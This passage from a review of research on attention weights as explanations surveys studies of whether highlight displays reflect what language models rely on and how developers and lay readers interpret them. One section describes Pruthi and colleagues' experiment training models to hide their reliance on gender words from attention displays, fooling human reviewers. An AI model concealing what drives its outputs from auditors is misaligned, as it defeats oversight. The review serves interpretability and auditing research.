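Annotators also judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction, for 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. For film reviews, they found the words relevant in 84% of the original cases and 12% of the shuffled ones, but shuffling lowered the model's accuracy only from 91% to 84%. For simple questions about short stories, shuffling lowered accuracy from 98% to 24%. The highlighted words in a film review can therefore look sensible even when the model's accuracy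 barely depends on their weights.

This study also found that shuffling the weights in two transformers, BERT and one built for translation, substantially reduced performance on all three kinds of task, including the classification of single texts. Vashishth and colleagues explain that a transformer computes each position's weights in relation to other positions, so the comparison with a volume control no longer applies. The finding that weights hardly matter in text classification therefore applies mostly to recurrent networks.

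But a model can depend on its attention without the word with the highest weight being the reason for its answer. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering, where the average τ between weights and gradients was between 0.17 and 0.30, lower than for film reviews. Vashishth and colleagues found that removing the single highest weight changed the output considerably in tasks with two texts. The two results are compatible because τ includes every irrelevant word in a passage, while the second test looked only at the highest weight. In tasks with two texts, the top of the ranking seems to be informative even if the rest of it is not.

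### Hiding a word from the display

Apart from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, none of the models discussed so far were trained to mislead. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) asked whether a developer could hide a model's use of particular words. One of their models classified people as surgeons or other physicians based on short biographies, which the researchers had selected so that gender strongly predicted the answer. The model's accuracy was 96.4% with words such as "she" and "Mr." and 93.8% without them.

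They then added a penalty to the training objective that grows with the total attention on gender words. In a recurrent model, the share of attention on these words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The method also worked on BERT. When they penalised whichever head put the most attention on the gender words, that head's share fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, and accuracy fell from 97.2% to 97.1%. BERT scored 95.0% without the gender words, so the manipulated model must still have been using them.

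Pruthi and colleagues found that the models got around the penalty in two ways. Recurrent networks pass information about gender to neighbouring words before the attention layer acts. In a separate task, where the model had to identify a person's gender, a manipulated recurrent model was still right more than 99% of the time after the researchers set the weights of all gendered words to zero. Models that can't pass information between words this way instead lengthen the vectors of the penalised words, which offsets the tiny weights.

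Three graduate students then looked at 50 biographies highlighted by the ordinary recurrent model and 50 by the manipulated one, and said for each whether gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and for none of the manipulated model's, although both models relied on gender. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the ordinary model 3.00 and the manipulated one 2.67. They gave 1.00 to a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, which tended to put all its attention on one uninformative word.

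Three readers are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but the 0% is hardly surprising, since the display no longer contained the evidence. The experiment matters most for audits, where a company might have a motive to hide something. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such concealment. An auditor could still have detected the model's reliance on the gender words by removing them and measuring the drop in accuracy, as the researchers did.

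### The case for using attributions instead

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that much of the debate was unnecessary. Its participants mostly wanted to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and they usually had in mind a developer who needs a faithful answer. Attribution methods are designed for this purpose and typically follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, which attention weights do not. Researchers were even testing attention by comparing it with gradients, so Bastings and Filippova asked why they didn't just use the gradients.

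Convenience is also a weak reason to use attention weights, because gradients take only about one line of code and one additional backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova cite work in which attribution methods matched words more accurately than attention did, even in translation, where researchers first used attention to show which words correspond.

The argument is strong for its stated purpose, but it doesn't show that any particular attribution method is accurate, and Bastings and Filippova didn't endorse one. They noted that deleting words creates unnatural text, which may be enough to change the output. They also noted that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense, and acknowledged that attention might be useful for other purposes and other users.

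### Individual heads in transformers

A transformer has many attention heads, so researchers can remove one and see how the model's performance changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies of this kind. In an early one, Michel and colleagues switched off BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues found that most heads could be removed without a severe loss in performance. A display that shows one head, or averages over all of them, could therefore show mostly weights that the model hardly needs.

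Removing heads one at a time can also mislead, because two heads may do the same job. Removing either one then changes little, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

Recent work on text-generating language models also finds that attention can look the same when behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. At the point where the model either used or avoided the forbidden word, the share of attention on that word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. A user could not have told from these weights whether the model was about to obey. But the figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a single head that made the difference.

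*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared different language models on the same inputs. Their average attention patterns were very similar, with squared correlations between 0.75 and 0.98, but they differed much more in which parts of the input changed their answers when removed. Two models can therefore produce nearly the same attention display while depending on different words. The study also compared ways of condensing one model's weights. Attention rollout, which traces weights back through the layers, was almost unrelated to a simple average over heads, with a squared correlation of at most 0.054. The colours a user sees in an attention display may therefore depend more on the designer's choice of method than on the model.

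### Highlights tested against known sources

All these studies share the problem that nobody knows the true cause of a prediction. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, avoided it for the narrow question of whether a model took its answer from a supplied text or from memory. They gave models false statements, for example that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the text, and one that answers "Newport" must have relied on its training. A good highlight should show which source the model used. In other cases, the model received two texts with different answers, and the highlight had to show which text the model had used.

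Sun and colleagues compared four kinds of highlight on five transformers with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen2.5. Two were attributions, one from deleting tokens and one from integrated gradients, a widely used gradient method. The third showed the attention weights of the most influential head in the last layer. The fourth, which they call MechLight, showed the attention weights of the head, from any layer, that most directly raised the score of the model's answer above that of the rival answer.

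Each highlight was judged by how much its five highest scores reduced the uncertainty about which source the model had used. A perfect highlight would remove all of it. With one contradictory text, deletion typically removed 19.8% and MechLight 16.5%, while integrated gradients and last-layer attention each removed about 9%. With two texts, MechLight removed 24.9% and deletion 17.9%. MechLight did best across all the tests.

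These results complicate the case for replacing attention with attributions, since a standard gradient method was as uninformative as last-layer attention, and the best method overall, MechLight, was a display of attention weights. MechLight differed from the other attention display in its choice of head. However, it must be given both the model's answer and a rival answer, an advantage it would often lack in practice because an ordinary question to a chatbot doesn't come with such a pair.

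Even the best result removed only a quarter of the uncertainty. All four methods became less accurate as the texts grew longer. In long inputs, the attention-based highlights also favoured the first text and the two attributions favoured the second, regardless of content. Any of these methods could point a user who asks a chatbot about several long documents to the wrong one.

The test also used only texts that contradicted the model's memory, which is the easier case to interpret. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods fail when the text and the model's knowledge overlap. This is common for users, for instance when a search tool gives an article on Canberra to a model that already knows the capital of Australia.

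### Learning which heads to use

The strongest evidence in attention's favour comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They accepted that averaging all heads is unreliable, and set out to learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, multiplies a head's attention to a passage by a coefficient for that head and adds up the results. A small invented example with two heads shows why this matters:

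| | Attention to sentence 1 | Attention to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Plain average | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Coefficients of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B | 0.55 | 0.17 |

The plain average ranks sentence 2 first, but the weighted sum ranks sentence 1 first if experience shows that head A is a good guide to what the model uses and head B is not.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example texts, removed random parts of each one 32 times, and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new response afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas deletion methods of similar quality need at least 32 runs for every response.

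The researchers tested AT2 on two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. For the reasoning model, AT2 scored the sentences of the reasoning trace as well as the input. To judge the scores, the researchers removed the five highest-scoring parts and measured how much less likely the response became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of random removals. AT2 consistently outperformed gradients and plain averaging of attention weights, and did about as well as methods that carry out many deletions for each text. On Phi-3.5-mini, plain averaging did poorly but AT2 still worked. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task being tested.

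In one example, Phi-3.5-mini processed a report on an American football game and gave 21 yards as the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One attention head gave high weights to 27, 21 and 25, the three distances the model had to compare. Two other heads gave high weights to apparently unrelated words. All three sets of weights were part of the calculation, but only the first would have helped a user check the answer.

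*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images. For each image region, it feeds the attention of every head into an estimator that predicts what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. In a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, the estimator receives 1,152 numbers per region.

AT2 settles part of the dispute. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that attention weights contain usable information, even about what a model relies on. But AT2 extracts that information by checking the weights against the effects of deleting text, the kind of evidence that Jain and Wallace, and Bastings and Filippova, had wanted people to use. Its output is an attribution that uses attention to save time, and it shares the weaknesses of deletion, including that a model may fill in the missing text. It also requires access to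 the model's internals, and has less information to use in newer designs that compute fewer attention weights.

None of this supports showing users the weights of an arbitrary head, or a plain average over heads, as the reason for an answer. Developers can still use raw weights to guess what a model is doing, provided they then test the guess by changing the input or removing the head, but a lay user who sees only coloured words cannot run that test.

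## Studies of developers and domain specialists

The debate over attention weights mostly assumed that a developer would be reading them, and Bastings and Filippova said so explicitly. Researchers have hardly checked whether people who understand heads and layers read a display of weights correctly, as we might expect. They have asked software engineers, doctors and machine learning researchers what they think of such displays, but have rarely given them a display and a question with a known answer. There seems to be no published study that does this with the attention weights of a text-generating language model, and the closest substitute used six questions about images.

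### Software professionals and generated code

Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, held nine online workshops with 43 employees of a large technology company. Seventeen were software engineers, and most of the others were researchers, data scientists or software architects. Forty of the 43 had worked with AI. Each workshop lasted about an hour and covered one use of a model: translating code between programming languages, completing a half-written program, or turning an English instruction into code.

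In the study by Sun and colleagues, participants first wrote down what they would want to know about the model. The researchers sorted these questions into 11 categories. The largest, with about 16% of the questions, concerned what input the model can take and how to word it. Questions about why the model had produced a particular output, which an attention display is supposed to answer, were the seventh-largest category.

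The researchers then presented four design ideas, including an attention display. When the user selects a piece of generated code, the display shades earlier tokens in yellow, more strongly where the attention weight is higher. The example for code translation used the model's real weights. The paper describes the shaded tokens as "responsible" for the selected output, a claim that raw weights can't support.

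Participants generally said the display would be useful. One thought it would train them to use the AI better. Another said they would change the highlighted part of the input and see whether the result improved. Participants also suggested changes, such as selecting whole lines instead of arbitrary stretches of code, selecting a whole function with one click, and editing a suspicious spot immediately. Two wanted an explanation in words alongside the colours, even though they read code for a living.

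None of the workshops tested whether participants read the display correctly. The translation example could have tested this, because the translated program contained a subtle bug, but the facilitator pointed out the bug at the start. The workshops were meant to collect needs and ideas, and the participants' praise is evidence that software professionals find such a display appealing. One of the uses they described is sounder than the display itself. A programmer who edits the highlighted line and runs the model again is testing the highlight, and will soon notice if the line made no difference.

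### Medical specialists and research articles

The workshop participants saw an attention display for only a few minutes. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical specialists each used one to sort 200 articles by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. They worked on a platform that many physicians use. A transformer called XLNet suggested a type for each article and gave its probability. The interface highlighted words in the abstract according to their attention weights, using a darker background, darker text or a bar under each word. Some abstracts had no highlighting, for comparison.

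After each article, the specialists rated how helpful the highlighted words had been, from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings. A dash marks an average that the paper shows only in a chart.

| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad syntheses | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trials | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
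| Non-randomised trials | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

No display scored much above the middle of the scale for any type of article. Bars scored lowest, although people can compare lengths more accurately than shades of colour. The specialists gave the model's probability an average rating above 4 for every type of article, whichever display they used.

They also filled in NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about workload. Lower scores are better in every column except the last.

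| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

Background colour seemed to make the work a little easier than plain text, while the other two displays made it more frustrating. The specialists thought they performed best with no highlighting, and Carvallo and colleagues attributed this to the specialists' familiarity with the ordinary interface. With only five people and standard deviations of 11 to 31 points, most of these differences could be due to chance.

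The low ratings may reflect these particular weights more than attention in general. Carvallo and colleagues took the weights from the last layer and averaged them over all heads, and both choices did poorly in the tests on models. The specialists may have been right to find the highlights unhelpful, and highlights from better-chosen heads might have been rated higher.

Like the workshops, this study measured opinions. It reports how helpful the specialists found each display and the probability, but not whether either helped them classify more articles correctly. Specialists could have found the probability helpful because the model was nearly always right (its average F1 score was 0.97), which would also have given them little practice at noticing when it was wrong.

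### Machine learning researchers

People who study transformers should be the best able to read attention weights. For *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) interviewed five machine learning researchers before building a tool that shows all 144 heads of a model such as BERT or GPT-2 at once. All five wanted to understand what individual heads do. Four hoped to find irregularities, and one of them said that a view of attention could reveal a model "looking at the wrong thing" even when its answer was correct. Another wanted to use the tool to form hypotheses, which the researchers would then test in other ways.

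Yeh and colleagues then showed the finished tool to two of the five experts and two new ones. All four were surprised that many heads in GPT-2 direct most of their attention to the first token. Later research has explained this pattern, called the attention sink, much better, but in 2023 it puzzled people who worked on such models. None of the four could explain why queries and keys differed so much in size in GPT-2 either. A lay user would be even less likely to know that a darkly shaded first word usually means the head is idle.

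The tool lets users hide the first token and rescale the other weights, which can make an idle head look focused. Yeh and colleagues note that the tool leaves out the value vectors, which they call an essential part of attention.

One expert asked about the tool's scatterplots, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The plots reduce long lists of numbers to two or three dimensions, which distorts the distances between them. Another expert worried that seeing every head and feature would be overwhelming and asked for a summary.

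### Model attention and programmers' gaze

*Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) compared the attention weights of three language models with where programmers look when reading code. Twenty-five developers answered questions about short programs, such as whether two processes could end up waiting for each other forever, while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers put the same questions to the models. The correlation was highest for CodeGen, at 0.23, which is weak. A processed version of CodeGen's weights correctly predicted the next line a developer would look at 47% of the time, compared with 42.3% for a prediction based on other developers' sessions.

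Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, compared how six models and human programmers attended to parts of a task description, and found consistent differences. The researchers also examined 211 incorrect programs and found five attention patterns that could explain many of the errors. They already knew that these programs were wrong, so this doesn't establish that a developer could spot an error from the pattern. In a user study, programmers often preferred a version of model attention calculated by altering the input and observing the effect. This is an attribution method and doesn't display attention weights, and the programmers' preference for it doesn't show that they read it correctly.

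Even a perfect match between programmers' gaze and a model's attention weights would not show that developers can read a display of those weights, because researchers compare two sets of numbers and nobody has to read a display. A model could also put its weights where a programmer looks and still base its answer on something else, as Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated models did.

If a display always highlights the lines a programmer would have checked anyway, it could be less useful for catching errors, because it looks equally sensible whether the code is right or wrong. Highlighting different lines doesn't prove that a display is bad, since it may accurately show that the model works differently from a person.

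### Readings scored against a known answer

*VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a real test of whether people can read attention weights. Its model was a transformer that answers questions about images, with 136 tables of attention weights for each question. The tool condenses each table into one coloured square that shows how concentrated the weights are, and users can open a square to see the weights.

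Six people with experience building neural networks learned to use the tool in sessions lasting about two hours in total. They then studied six pairs of an image and a question with the model's answer hidden, and predicted whether the model would be right, what it would answer, and whether it had reasoned properly or relied on a bias in its training data. Their predictions were right about 75% of the time for the model's correctness, 61% for its answer and 75% for its reasoning.

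These scores are encouraging but hard to interpret. If every expert judged all six pairs, 75% means 27 correct judgements out of 36. Jaunet and colleagues had balanced the pairs between successes and failures, so giving the same verdict every time would have scored about half. But the experts also saw the image and the question, and someone who knows such models can often tell that a question is hard or guess the usual answer to it. No group did the task without attention weights, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed. The score for detecting bias is also less reliable because the researchers inferred the correct judgement from how rare the question was, without direct evidence of how the model had reached its answer.

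*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) shows why the missing group matters. In a similar task, users predicted whether a model would answer a question about an image correctly. Those who saw only the image and the question were right 57.18% of the time, compared with 56.87% for those who also saw where the model's attention fell. People tended to expect a correct answer when the attention fell on a relevant part of the image, but the model could still answer incorrectly in those cases.

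Pruthi and colleagues' experiment with biographies comes close to a reading test on text. Readers detected the influence of gender in 66% of predictions, but this figure can't count as a score. It is unclear which individual predictions depended on the gender words, since the model was still right in most cases without them.

Where attention displays have clearly helped experts, someone tested the interpretation of the display by changing the model. In one *VisQA* example, the model answered "yes" when asked whether an image contained both knives and pizzas, although there was no knife. The display showed that the attention heads hardly attended to "and", while 19 of them concentrated on "both". When the researchers made those 19 heads spread their attention evenly, the answer changed to "no". Making the same change for all 34 questions in their data that contained "and" raised accuracy from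 62% to 76%, or about five more correct answers.

Developers may read attention weights correctly, but no study has properly tested this. Until one does, a company can't treat its engineers' inspection of an attention display as evidence that a model relies on the right information, or defend an unclear display by saying that specialists understand it. The test would not be difficult to run, because researchers can already build cases with a known source, such as the false statement about Newport County. They could hide the answer and ask developers which source the model had used, showing one group the real weights, a second group shuffled weights and a third group no weights. If the first group did no better than the others, expertise would not be enough to make the display useful.

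### How data scientists read other explanation tools

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence about developers' competence comes from studies of tools that display attributions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied two such tools, SHAP and a set of charts for a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to show as one curve per input. The task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, so no language model was involved.

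The researchers gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a trained model, one of the tools and a printed tutorial. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a sudden peak at that age in the charts. Any sign of suspicion or confusion counted as noticing a problem, but participants noticed only 2.5 of the six on average. Only 4 of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One participant remarked that age 38 seemed to have the greatest positive influence on income, didn't know why, and concluded that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

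Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and asked them what the charts' axes represented. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis in the chart that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the charts of the whole model. About half misunderstood the axes completely and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Participants who used the simpler model's charts answered more questions correctly than those who used SHAP.

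Some participants received falsified charts in which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. Compared with those who saw the real charts, these participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as confident in the explanations and as willing to put the model into use. Across the survey, about two thirds of participants considered the model ready.

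Participants who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model. But one participant with four years of experience saw nothing suspicious in the falsified charts, and others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. In a follow-up, Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users likewise misused such tools or trusted them too much.

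These results don't transfer directly to attention weights, but there is little reason to expect attention to be easier to interpret. A SHAP chart of census data shows one score for each of a few familiar inputs, such as age and education. To read an attention display, a developer also has to know which head and layer the weights come from, whether the first token is an attention sink, and what the value vectors contribute.

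A developer's misreading of a chart can also mislead people who never see it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, who often used explanations to build trust between colleagues in different roles, as well as trust in the model. Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants said they would use the charts to convince a customer that the model was ready, including one who had been looking at falsified charts.

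### The tools developers use

Few developers seem to rely on attention displays. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software, ten in industry and five at universities. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient methods. Only one mentioned attention-based methods. The interviewees most wanted explanations to be faithful and easy to understand, and 11 of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their purposes.

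Several participants found it difficult to judge an explanation's quality because they had no correct explanation to compare it with. Others reported that an explanation that made sense to them could be unclear to a client. Technical training was not always enough. In one example, an engineer had to interpret explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts without knowing the medicine. The specialists in Carvallo and colleagues' study knew the medicine but had no reason to know what an average over attention heads leaves out.

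The sample is small and probably favours people interested in the subject, since only 14 of the 94 experts the researchers first contacted agreed to take part. The interviews ended in September 2024 and mostly concerned models that sort texts into categories. The interviewees found their usual methods too resource-intensive to run on large language models, and Dhaini and colleagues expected developers to move to methods designed for them.

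## Experiments on how lay readers interpret highlighted text

The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread charts even though they had been given a tutorial. Lay users rarely get one, and highlighted text seems not to need one, because a darker word means a more important word. Several experiments have tested whether readers interpret the colours this way. This question is separate from whether the scores behind the colours are correct, since people can misread even a perfectly faithful highlight.

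### Rating the importance of coloured words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews. The workers believed that a model was classifying each review as positive or negative. Every word was highlighted in some shade of red, and the workers rated one randomly chosen word per sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model. In "Great Service, Thanks Don.", for instance, they might rate "Don".

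The researchers had no model and drew the shades at random, separately for each worker, so "Don" was dark for some and pale for others. Because the shades were unrelated to the words, any effect of a word's length or meaning on its rating had to come from the reader. If readers had relied on colour alone, two words in the same shade would have received the same rating on average.

Nothing determines whether a medium red should be a 4 or a 5, so Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings instead of counting errors. The model predicts each rating by adding up several curves, including one for colour, one for word length and one for sentence length. It also allows for workers who give high ratings to everything. A flat curve means that the factor made no difference to the ratings once the others were taken into account.

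They repeated the study in German with 25 people, who believed the model was checking facts. A third study used English reviews again, with 60 new participants and real scores from integrated gradients. "Yes" in the table marks a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
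| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repetition (how many sentences the reader has already rated) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's shade within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| How positive or negative the word is | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |
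| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |

Colour had by far the strongest effect, so the workers understood the basic idea. But word length also mattered in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They could not fully explain the fall, and in German the ratings levelled off at about 15 letters instead.

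Workers gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Their ratings also rose gradually during the session, perhaps because they avoided high ratings at first to leave room for stronger examples. The rise continued through all 150 sentences in English but stopped about halfway in German. A user who checks many highlighted answers in a row might therefore read the same shade as more important toward the end than at the start.

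Readers also compared shades within a sentence. One worker counted four shades of red and rated a word 3 because its shade was the third darkest. This is a sensible way to read a ranking, but it does not work if a designer uses one colour scale for all texts and expects readers to compare shades across them.

The workers' own opinions also affected their ratings. In the first study, they rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the colour alone would explain. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. That isn't quite a misreading, because the question asked what the worker thought had mattered to the model, and the random colours gave them good reason to doubt the display. The same doubt would lead a reader to a roughly correct conclusion with an attention display, where punctuation often has large weights but contributes little,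 but it would mislead a reader shown an accurate attribution. Doubt is less likely to explain the effect of word length, which also appeared with real scores.

These ratings don't measure how often a distortion would change a reader's conclusion. Because colour had the most influence on the ratings, most people would probably still find the darkest word in a sentence. Comparisons between similar shades are less reliable, especially when one word is longer than the other.

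### Neighbouring words

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how important the next word seems to readers. If "New" is dark, for example, "York" might seem more important than its own shade indicates. One hundred crowd workers rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, believing that a model was checking facts. Sixty-four saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model.

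With random scores, the effect of a neighbouring word's colour depended on whether the two words formed a common phrase. If they did and the second word had a medium shade, its rating moved towards the colour of the word on its left. If the words were unrelated, the rating moved away from the neighbour's colour, so a medium red seemed weaker next to a dark word. Both effects also appeared with SHAP scores, but within phrases they came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of nearby words depend on one another. A designer could not yet predict which way a neighbour would shift a word's rating.

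The study also reproduced the effects of word length, repetition, capital letters and grammatical role with both kinds of score. With random scores, sentence length and position in the sentence had no significant effect. Across the two papers, word length affected ratings in all five experiments and repetition in four. Only the German study found evidence that position matters.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether designers should keep colouring single words. The problem could be worse for today's language models, which process text as tokens, some of which are only pieces of words. These pieces belong together even more closely than "New" and "York", and if a display colours "em" and "powers" separately, the reader has to judge each half. Neither paper tested highlights on pieces of words.

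### Highlights made by people and by machines

Users have to decide whether an answer is right, which involves more than rating one word. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested highlights on that task. They first asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and either highlight the words that supported their answer or explain it in writing. They then produced machine highlights for BERT's answers, using integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the layers from the answer to the input words. People had highlighted about 15 words per passage, so the machine highlights showed only the 15 highest-scoring words. Human and machine highlights overlapped by only about 21%.

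Another 136 people each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. They believed that every answer and explanation came from an AI system. Each person saw one type of explanation or none. The table covers the groups that saw highlights and the group that judged the same questions without them.

| Display | Correct judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 80.8% |
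| No highlight | 95 of 120 | 79.2% |
| Relevance propagation | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
| Human highlights | 92 of 128 | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 | 71.7% |

Participants rated human highlights an average of 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients on a five-point scale, and took significantly longer with integrated gradients. Yet the group with the least helpful highlights made the most correct judgements. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people who found the highlights unconvincing checked the answers more carefully, and that a good explanation of a wrong answer makes people more likely to accept it.

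One of their examples shows how this could happen. The question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death, and the passage gives the answer as "Khagan". BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the machine highlight included the words "posthumously declared". These words come from the part of the passage that the wrong answer is based on, and they seem to fit the question. A hurried reader could easily take them as confirmation that the answer is right.

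The figures in the table support this account less firmly than the example does. The differences are not statistically significant, and Pafla and colleagues say their study was too small to detect the small effects typical in this field. The wrong answers could also differ between groups, because the wrong answers shown with human highlights came from people who had misunderstood the passage.

The main evidence is a set of negative correlations. Among participants who saw an explanation, those who trusted the system more made fewer correct judgements (r = −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). But participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers. Anyone who had noticed that half the answers were wrong had good reason to trust the system less and to call an explanation of a wrong answer unhelpful. The correlations could therefore arise even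 if no highlight misled anyone.

Across all groups in the study, participants wrongly rejected only 29 of 544 right answers but accepted 261 of 544 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 48%. Highlights that people liked did not measurably reduce this over-reliance. The passages were under 175 words, short enough to read in full, and highlights might save more work in a long document. Pafla and colleagues advise designers to offer highlights as a way to explore a text and not to call them explanations.

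### Attention highlights and reading speed

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) used attention weights, which none of the experiments above did. In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, they measured how quickly people could classify a text when the weights determined which words stood out. They took the weights from the last layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, averaged them over the heads, and used only those of the position from which the model makes its classification.

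The participants were 100 employees of a data science consultancy, so they were not typical lay readers. Each classified 100 short texts. Fifty participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, and two groups of 25 chose between two film genres. The words were highlighted in shades of blue set by attention, LIME, SHAP or a random generator, with the source chosen at random. The table gives the average time per text and the share of correct classifications.

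| Task | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10.5 s, 96.1% | 10.8 s, 96.4% | 10.7 s, 95.4% | 11.2 s, 95.2% |
| First genre task | 9.1 s, 80.9% | 8.7 s, 79.1% | 8.7 s, 80.4% | 8.8 s, 79.9% |
| Second genre task | 10.9 s, 85.9% | 11.3 s, 84.9% | 11.7 s, 80.0% | 12.3 s, 83.0% |

People were significantly faster with attention highlights than with random colours in two of the three tasks, by about 0.7 and 1.4 seconds. In the first genre task, none of the methods saved time. Bhan and colleagues conclude that attention works about as well as LIME and SHAP and requires less computation.

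The highlights successfully drew the eye to words that reveal a text's topic or tone. This makes them plausible, but participants weren't asked about the model, so the experiment can't show that they understood it better. Bhan and colleagues also used only texts that the model had classified correctly. Highlights that help people reach the right answer faster on such texts might lead them to the wrong one faster when the model is mistaken. Nobody read plain text, so part of the gain could come from random colours slowing people down.

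### Corrected shading and bars

If readers distort colours in a predictable way, a designer could adjust the colours in advance to compensate. In their third study, Schuff and colleagues used the curves from their first study to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate. They made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker, and repeated the adjustment until the predicted distortion had shrunk. This removed 84.3% of the predicted distortion for the sentence "I remain unhappy."

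The researchers also tried bars, which showed each word's score as a height in a separate area. The bars had a fixed minimum and maximum height, and word length did not affect their size. Each of the 60 participants rated 50 sentences with the original shading, 50 with corrected shading and 50 with bars.

The bars removed the effect of word length, but corrected shading only replaced it with a different distortion that was just as strong. Ratings no longer drifted over the session with corrected shading, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success. However, the drift was not statistically significant with the original shading in this study either, so there was little to correct. Most other distortions persisted with both repairs. Readers still judged words relative to others in the sentence, even with bars, whose fixed scale should have made this unnecessary.

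Bars seem to be the better fix when readers need to compare words fairly, but people may not like them. The medical specialists in Carvallo and colleagues' study found them the most frustrating display. Neither fix corrects for readers who judge a word by their own opinion of it. Schuff and colleagues think this would require a correction fitted to each individual.

### Captions written by a language model

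Another approach is to put the highlight into words, for example "The words *terrible* and *waste* mattered most for the negative verdict." Unlike an explanation that the model writes for its own answer, such a caption is meant to report scores that another method has already calculated. This adds a second possible source of error, because the caption may misreport the scores, which may themselves misrepresent the model.

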